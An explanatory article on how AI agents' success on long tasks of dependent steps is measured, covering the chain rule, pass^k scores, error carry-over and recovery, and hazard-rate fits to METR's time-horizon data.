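# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on tasks made of dependent steps

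## What a chained task is and how agents are scored on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands and opening files, and using the results to choose what to do next. Companies and research institutes test agents before relying on them, and many of these tests are long tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. People use the scores to support claims that an agent is reliable enough to use, or that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. Both claims depend on how results on single steps combine into a result for the whole task, and dependent steps combine differently from separate exam questions.

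### A job with three steps

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to turn a folder of sales files into a stock order. The agent first merges the files into one table, removing duplicates and putting the dates in a single format. It then uses the table to forecast next quarter's sales for each store, and uses the forecast to work out how many units each store should order. A duplicate left in the table inflates the forecast, which makes the order too large.

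A chained task is one whose steps the agent must pass in order, or whose later steps use the results of earlier ones. A run is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls a run an episode. It uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting, and "harness" for the surrounding software that executes the model's commands, stores its notes and retries after errors. A test score measures the agent and harness together, because the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

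A step can include many actions, and the agent may issue forty commands while it cleans the table. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend defining each stage by a condition its result must meet, such as a test the code must pass, rather than by a number of commands. The clean table is then a milestone, an intermediate result that testers use to record progress or to start a test partway through. Milestones can also help to estimate the rate of full success when it is too rare to observe directly.

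A long task is not necessarily a chained one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide them up. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings in a codebase with a database migration of only a few stages, each built on the last. Counting an agent's actions can also mislead. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. They therefore define long tasks by whether the outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors.

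### Scores for a set of runs

In a hypothetical example, one agent attempts the retailer's job 100 times, starting from the beginning each time, and a run ends when the agent fails a step.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Passed, as a share of runs that reached it | Passed, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean table | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2. Forecast | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
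| 3. Stock order | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The full success rate is the share of complete runs, started from the beginning, that reach the goal. Here it is 45%. In the retailer's job, a run reaches the goal when it passes the last step, but benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) may define "solved" differently. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, requires the agent to meet every local goal and further conditions on delivery and integrity. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) instead computes a weighted score over subtasks and counts a task as solved once the score passes a threshold.

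The average number of steps completed is (80 + 60 + 45) / 100, or 1.85 of 3. Many benchmarks publish some version of this average because a pass-or-fail score on a long task doesn't distinguish an agent that gets nowhere from one that misses only the last check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer work, gives partial credit over about 27 checkpoints per task and checks them all against the final state, in no fixed order. But the average is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes the whole task. If 85 runs had stopped after the forecast and 15 after the clean table, the average would still be 1.85, with no run finished. *HeLM* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, reports a similar pattern. The comparison systems earn partial credit for subtasks but fall to near zero on most tasks under strict scoring, because they do things in the wrong order or do not stop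 when they should.

Averages also depend on whether testers count steps the agent never attempted. The 100 runs contain 300 possible steps, of which the agent attempted 240 and passed 185. The average is 62% if all 300 steps count and 77% if only the attempted steps do. *SkillHorizon* keeps goals from unattempted stages in the denominator, as in the 62% figure.

The conditional step rate is the share of runs that pass a step among those that reached it, which here is 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75 for the three steps. It shows where the difficulty is better than the average does, but the rate for each later step is based on fewer runs. The rate for the stock order is based on only 60 runs, and these are not a random sample because they all passed the first two steps.

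To get more data on late steps, testers can start the agent partway through the task, from a prepared state that they built themselves. For example, they might give it a correct table and ask only for the forecast. *EvoArena* (2026) does this with software projects, replacing what the agent wrote with the reference solution after each step so that earlier mistakes cannot accumulate.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting state of the code affects an agent's success. They collected 100 chains of related software bugs, mostly three bugs long, and ran seven language models on each chain in several settings. On average, the agents repaired 58.9% of bugs when all earlier bugs already had their correct fixes, and 36.5% when they worked on top of their own earlier repairs. They repaired the first bug in a chain about equally often in both settings, so the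 drop came from later bugs.

### The chain rule

In the invented record the three conditional rates multiply to the full success rate: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45. This is no coincidence. For any three events, the probability that all of them happen is

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

This is the chain rule of probability. In 80/100 × 60/80 × 45/60, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 45/100. The steps don't have to be independent. The product is still 45% even if a flaw in the table ruins the forecast, or if one misreading spoils a third of all runs, because the conditional rates already account for any dependence between steps.

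Multiplying the shares in the table's last column, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, gives about 22%, less than half the true rate. Jin and colleagues' results include a real example, because their agents continued down the chain after failing to fix a bug. Working on its own earlier repairs, GPT-5.5 fixed 62.5% of first bugs, 40.5% of second bugs and 28.2% of third bugs. The product is about 7%, but the model completed about 23% of whole chains because its successes fell largely in the same chains.

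Multiplying the success rates of the steps requires an extra assumption when the conditional rates are replaced with rates measured elsewhere. Suppose the agent passes the forecast 90% of the time when testers supply a correct table, and the stock order 90% of the time when it starts from a correct forecast. Then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 predicts a full success rate of about 65%, but the recorded rate is 45%. The prediction assumes that the agent works as well from its own table, if that table passed the check, as from one the testers built, and as well after a long history of commands as from a fresh start. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the product of such rates as a baseline to compare with complete runs.

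An agent's success rate on the first steps of a task may fall when the task is made longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two openly available models the same step-by-step task at two lengths and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on these steps was lower in the version with twice as many steps. Errors in the extra steps cannot explain the drop, because those steps come later. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. The task was synthetic, so the size of the drop may be different in office work, but the result shows that a per-step success rate depends on the setting in which it is measured.

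### Scores for repeated runs and for task length

Two further scores cover several runs of the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because pass@k suits work where one success is enough. A programmer can often generate ten attempts at a piece of code, test them and keep one that works. An airline's agent gets one attempt per customer, and has to succeed again when the next customer makes the same request.

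If c of n runs of a task succeed, the standard estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Testers then average over tasks. For the retailer's job, with n = 100, c = 45 and k = 3, pass^3 is about 9% and pass@3 about 84%. Differences of this size occur in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, and the model Kimi-K3 has a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%. On 48 multi-stage data analyses in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54% of the tasks and all three right on 31%.

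The time horizon compares tasks of different lengths. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. Zhao writes the curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a half-hour horizon at 80%.

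A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may still be too unreliable to be given some shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the limits of the measure. The available tasks also limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably, and METR's page describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used. In November 2026, METR researchers published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains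 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Where dependence comes from

Some dependence comes from the order of the steps. In the invented record, 40 runs never reached the stock order. Scoring those runs zero is correct for the finished job, but it isn't evidence that the agent can't calculate an order. How much of this dependence there is depends on the test's design, and Jin and colleagues avoided it by letting every chain run to its end.

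Errors also carry over from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get an address from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 74 of the 95 failed runs they sampled, a wrong belief or other faulty state persisted and the agent used it again later. The count is approximate because a language model annotated the runs, with no human check of agreement beyond a comparison with existing labels.

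Jin and colleagues used a more direct method, retrying later bugs that agents had failed to fix, this time from a correct state. Of 663 such failures, 318 (48%) became successes. Some of these will be luck, since a second attempt can succeed with nothing changed. When the researchers could trace the damage to a single file, the cause was usually something the agent had left undone earlier, and much less often an unnecessary edit. In a few configurations, though, agents completed slightly more chains when building on their own earlier work, which Jin and colleagues attribute to useful context left by a correct earlier fix.

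A shared cause can help or hurt all the steps of a run without any step affecting another. If the agent happens to open a note that explains the column names, its table, forecast and order all improve. The cause may also lie outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model's provider cut short 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, regardless of what the agent was doing.

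Finally, repeated runs share the same task and the same agent. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that, for a single task, pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent. Applying that formula to an average over different tasks can give a result that is far too low. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 58.31% of single runs and has a pass^20 of 46.89%, while the formula gives about 0.002%.

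### Local independence

Results from repeated runs of a task can be correlated when its difficulty is unknown, yet independent once it is known. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time on each easy task and 10% of the time on each hard one, in a test with equal numbers of both. Someone who draws a task without knowing its type should expect a 50% chance of success. If the first run succeeds, the task is probably easy, and the estimate for a second run of the same task rises to 82%. Someone who knew from the start that the task was easy would keep the same 90% estimate after the first run.

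Local independence is the assumption that, once we know the agent's ability and the difficulty of each task or step, one result gives no further information about another. Zhao applies this assumption to repeated runs, treating runs of the same task as independent and equally likely to succeed. This is a reasonable starting point when every run starts fresh under the same conditions.

This assumption is much harder to defend for the steps within a run. Even if we knew exactly how good the agent is at forecasting and how difficult this forecast is, we would still lower our expectations if we learned that the table contains duplicates. A misread instruction has the same effect, because neither ability nor difficulty reflects what went wrong in this particular run. Any such failure of the assumption is called local dependence. Item response models estimate test takers' ability and questions'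 difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their standard form they assume local independence, so they would treat the 240 attempted steps in the retailer's record as 240 separate pieces of evidence.

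## What multiplying step success rates gets right and wrong

### The formula for independent steps

If an agent passes each of N steps with probability p, and its result on one step tells us nothing about the others, it completes all N with probability

p^N.

Small failure rates add up quickly under this formula. An agent that passes 99% of steps completes a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. At 99.9%, its task success rate doesn't fall below half until the task has 693 steps.

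The formula correctly implies that a tiny improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible, as the second comparison shows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for H, the task length at which an agent succeeds at a rate s, and gets H = ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. The paper also reports how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, these lengths correspond to step success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 could do a task five times as long.

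The formula assumes that every step has the same success rate, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Multiplying each step's own rate removes the first assumption. The other two cause more trouble, because when they fail, the result depends on which rates are multiplied. By the chain rule, the product of the conditional step rates, each measured only on runs where every earlier step succeeded, always equals the full success rate. But testers often have only plain step rates, the share of all runs in which the agent gets a step right regardless of what happened earlier. To measure these, they must let each run continue after a failure, as Jin and colleagues did with their chains of bugs.

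### How far dependence can move the result

Suppose an agent runs a five-step task 100 times and each step fails in 10 of those runs, for a step success rate of 0.9. If the same 10 runs fail every step, the other 90 runs succeed. If no run fails more than one step, 50 runs fail and 50 succeed. The full success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplying the step rates, which assumes that steps fail independently, gives 0.59.

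In general, full success can't exceed the lowest step rate. It also can't fall below 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or below zero if that sum exceeds 1. The range between these limits soon becomes too wide to be useful. For ten steps at 0.9, the limits are 0 and 0.9, and for the 69 steps at 0.99, they are 0.31 and 0.99. In all these examples, the result for independent steps is closer to the lower limit, so dependence has more room to raise full success than to lower it.

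*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the product can be too low or too high, using two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on a single coin toss. The product is 1/4. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent never completes it. In either case, the product is wrong for the task even if the agent states its chance of success on each step perfectly. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 completed about 23% of chains, close to the upper limit of about 28% set by its success rate on third bugs.

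### A shared cause raises full success

Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in half its runs. It passes each step 99% of the time when it reads them correctly and 81% of the time when it doesn't, so its average step success rate is 90%. On a ten-step task, the runs with correct readings succeed 90% of the time (0.99^10) and the runs with misreadings succeed 12% of the time (0.81^10), so the agent completes the whole task in 51% of runs. Multiplying the average rate across the ten steps would give 0.9^10, or 35%.

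Multiplying the average step success rate underestimates how often whole runs succeed because failures are concentrated in the bad runs. A bad run contains about two failed steps on average, but one is enough to ruin it. Even weak dependence between steps can produce this gap. In the example, the correlation between any two steps is only 0.09, where 1 means they always pass or fail together.

For two steps, the full success rate equals the product of the step success rates plus the covariance of the step outcomes, so a positive correlation always raises it above the product. With three or more steps, the full success rate can fall below the product in contrived cases even when the steps are positively correlated. This can't happen if passing all the earlier steps never makes the next one less likely to succeed, because each step's success rate after those passes is then at least as high as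 its overall rate.

Real runs can divide in a similar way. In a simulated vending-machine business described by Chen and colleagues, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) was. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption of independent steps a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, since outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous.

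### Carried-over errors lower it, and recovery restores it

Multiplying step success rates overestimates success on the whole task when the rates were measured from clean starting states and mistakes cause failures in later steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, has a category for turns in which the agent's work is correct in itself but relies on a wrong earlier result. This was the largest category of errors specific to long interactions, which together made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures.

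Wang and colleagues describe the process with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step:

- A clean run picks up an error with probability q and becomes contaminated.
- A contaminated run recovers with probability r and becomes clean again. It fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.
- A failed run stays failed.

For illustration, they set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. Take 1,000 runs with a recovery probability of 0.25. After the first step, 970 are clean and 30 are contaminated. In the second step, about 29 of the clean runs pick up an error, while seven or eight of the contaminated runs recover and one or two fail. Repeating the calculation for 100 steps, with different values of r, gives these results:

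| Recovery probability per step (r) | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The 5% in the first row is p^N with p = 0.97, the share of runs that never pick up an error. In the last row, clean runs pick up errors at the same rate, but 58% of runs end clean because the agent repairs most of the errors. The formula therefore gives the correct share of runs that never pick up an error, but it can greatly underestimate the share of jobs that get finished.

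In the same model, step success rates measured from prepared states can be too high, because only contaminated runs fail. A tester who starts every step from a clean state and checks only whether the run fails at that step would see no failures and predict 100% success, but without recovery, 89% of complete runs fail.

Given enough time, a contaminated run recovers with probability r/(r + b), where r is the rate at which the agent recovers and b is the rate at which errors become fatal. When b is 0.05, this probability is 50% if r is 0.05 and 83% if r is 0.25. The model also assumes that a run's next state depends only on its current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this type to records of real agents, and warns that the models' results are meaningful only if checks of fit support this assumption.

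### Evidence on errors that lead to more errors

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

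The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a long history does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this, since the researchers chose which histories contained errors.

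Not every model shows this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The kind of step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models from the same family could keep a simple count, whereas those Sinha and colleagues tested had failed to keep a running total. The paper's explanation is that the count required only adding one, while the total required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

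This kind of carry-over can't reduce the share of runs with no mistakes, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters for jobs that an agent can still complete after a mistake, including most office and software work.

Older figures from *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, seem to show the same effect but are harder to interpret. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of the 2,294 runs contained at least one failed edit. The failed edit may have misled the model, or the edits that fail once may be the difficult ones. The second explanation would work as in the example of the misread instructions, where an agent that has failed one step is very probably in a bad run. Its expected success on the next step therefore falls from 90% to 82%, although no step has affected another.

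Comparing runs of the same model on the same task reduces this problem. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that did so with Toolathlon, a test of tool use. After a call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it. The comparison rules out differences between tasks as the cause, but not a misreading that affected a whole run from the start.

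*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, also provides direct evidence that agents are poor at recovering from errors. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 66.9% of runs from a clean start but recovered from only 12.0% of its failed states. Without a hint, the six models noticed between 19.8% and 37.7% of errors, and took between 9 and 42 steps on average to do so. The failed states used in the study come from failures, so they probably exclude slips that an agent corrected at once, and recovery from errors of all kinds is likely to be more common.

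The same study suggests that avoiding errors and recovering from them are separate skills. Further training on successful clean runs raised one model's ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on recovery had a large effect. A model trained this way recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's failed states, more than Kimi-K3 did, although its clean-start success rate was only 24.5%. In the three-state model, an agent can have a low q but also a very low r, and tests from clean states would mostly miss the low r.

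Agents often fail to recover even when they have the information they need. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the faulty state. A common response was to change the next action but keep the belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it can't give an overall recovery rate, but it shows that detecting an error doesn't guarantee recovery.

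A second model checking the work would first have to find the error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B identified the exact step where a failure began in fewer than one in five software runs. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that accurate recovery by a model raises success on complete tasks, but warned that inaccurate recovery attempts by weaker agents can take a run further off course.

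### Can correlated errors explain failure on long tasks?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that success falls faster with task length than p^N predicts, and attribute this to positively correlated errors. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. They sorted the tasks by estimated human working time into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (up to 30 minutes), long (up to two hours) and very long. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones.

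To compare this with the formula, they treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on long tasks, and the model achieved 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues give only two such examples. Doing the same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short, observed | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
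|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
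| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts. Only Qwen3 30B fell well short, and uncertainty about its short-task success rate could account for that. If the true rate were 67.2%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the formula would predict 20% on long tasks. On medium tasks, six models fell below the prediction, some by a wide margin. That shortfall needs explaining, but it doesn't appear across all models and task lengths.

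Positive correlation is the wrong explanation for it, because at fixed step rates, errors that tend to occur together raise full success, as in the example of the misread instructions. Khanal and colleagues base their argument on the number of failed steps per run, which does vary more when errors are positively correlated. But if the average number stays the same, runs with many failures leave fewer for the rest, so more runs can have none. The upper limit they derive for full success also fails in a simple case. If each of ten steps fails 10% of the time, always in the same runs, full success is 90%, but their limit is below 1%.

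*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) similarly claims that success can fall below p^n when one wrong assumption causes a cascade of errors. A cascade lowers full-task success, but it also lowers the average step success rates, and full-task success is higher than the product of those lower rates. Full-task success falls below the product only if failures are spread over different runs, which could happen if an agent has a fixed budget and careful work on one step leaves too little for the next.

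The shortfall has simpler explanations. The medium tasks are different tasks rather than pairs of short ones, and their steps may be harder. Human time is also an unreliable guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The exponents of two and four are therefore rough guesses. Measuring failure per minute of human working time would avoid guessing the number of steps, but it would not make the tasks equally hard.

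The longer setting may also lower the success rate on every step. Zhao found that the same first steps became less accurate in a longer task. The harness also ended each run after 120,000 input tokens, a limit that longer tasks are more likely to reach.

One of Khanal and colleagues' own results supports these explanations. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. These runs had no earlier subtask from which errors could carry over, so the likelier cause is that long tasks are harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues instead treat the increase as a sign of correlated errors.

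### What a per-step reliability of 0.61 means

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) uses the formula to project how agents would perform on longer tasks. The study ran nine models, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026, on four synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. A constant success rate per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. From a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 for 8 steps, 0.36 for 15, 0.33 for 20, 0.30 for 30 and 0.24 for 100.

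These figures don't follow from 0.61, because 0.61^8 is about 0.02. No single per-step rate gives all five projections, since a success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps requires 0.90 per step and 0.24 over 100 steps requires nearly 0.99.

Most likely, 0.61 is an average over combinations of model and task, and each projection averages the success rates calculated separately for each combination. Mittal does not state this, but an invented mixture shows that it could produce the projections. If 25% of combinations have a step success rate of 0.9995, 27% have a rate of 0.945 and 48% have a rate of 0.22, the mean is 0.61, and averaging their separate success rates reproduces all five projections. The weakest combinations lower the mean but contribute almost no successes at 8 steps, and by 100 steps nearly all successes come from the strongest. The choice of model and task acts as a shared cause, as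 the misread instructions did.

On this reading, 0.61 isn't the reliability of any particular agent, and raising it to a power gives a meaningless result. The projection of 0.42 also predicts individual agents' success poorly. In Mittal's tool-use task, where the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one point after another, success at 8 steps ranged from zero for three models to 87% for Qwen2.5-72B.

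The assumption that every step has the same success rate can fail even for one model on one task. Qwen2.5-72B always completed the tool-use task at 2 and 4 steps, but succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps and 13% at 16. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so the 8-step result predicts 76% at 16 steps. The published rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the predicted and observed rates.

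Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the risk of failure rises during a run. But the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so the 44% includes many steps from runs that had already gone wrong. To test whether error-free runs also become more likely to fail, we need to measure accuracy only in runs that have had no errors so far.

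## How the chance of failure changes with task length

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, which studies how long patients live or machines last. A survival curve S(t) gives the chance of reaching t without failing. In the retailer's job, S(t) is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 after the three steps. The hazard at each step is one minus the conditional step rate, so it is 0.20 for the clean table and 0.25 for both the forecast and the stock order.

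Several researchers have applied survival analysis to METR's time-horizon data, with t as the time a skilled person needs for the task. The data show only whether each run completed its task, not how far it got, so the researchers estimate the survival curve by comparing success rates across tasks of different lengths.

### A constant hazard

The simplest model has the same hazard for every minute of human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it as an explanation of METR's results. Success then declines exponentially with length, as in radioactive decay:

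S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon and also the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. As with p^N, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. How we divide the task makes no difference, since one 60-minute task and six 10-minute tasks in a row carry the same risk. An agent that has worked for hours without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

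The horizon at a success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a two-hour half-life would reach 80% on tasks of 39 minutes, but 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

Ord drew exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard, over METR's fits for six agents. He judged that they matched the data about as well with one parameter fewer, but did no formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes 80% horizons as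 generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

The constant-hazard model fitted people much less well. About half of the human attempts succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts about 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the model's value for six hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

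### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post reanalysing METR's data, fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1 this is the exponential curve. The hazard falls with length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. METR's own curve is the log-logistic,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

whose hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and otherwise rises and then falls.

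Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model and for the human test takers. It was about 0.37 for the humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly related to capability.

Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6. An agent with this k would succeed more often on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard.

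Estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. However, its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Hamilton's fits only include models up to Opus 4.5, not the more capable ones released since.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better than the other for seven models. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) also found that the two did similarly well at predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit.

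The table shows the three curves' predictions for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The Weibull curve has k = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve has β = 0.83, so these two are equally steep at the 50% point.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
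| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 28 seconds |

Between half an hour and four hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most two percentage points. METR had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, which is too few to detect such a difference. But as tasks get shorter, the failure rate falls faster on the log-logistic curve. On short tasks, it is roughly proportional to t^k for the Weibull curve and to t^β for the log-logistic, so making a task ten times shorter divides the failure rate by about four on the Weibull curve and by about seven on the log-logistic. As a result, two curves with the same 50% horizon give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of nearly five.

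Ord puts the gap at about twentyfold for the curves Hamilton fitted. The two curves in the table have the same midpoint and steepness, but fitted curves can differ in either, and small differences grow when the curves are extrapolated this far.

The log-logistic curve also fits short tasks poorly. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them make the whole fit shallower. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

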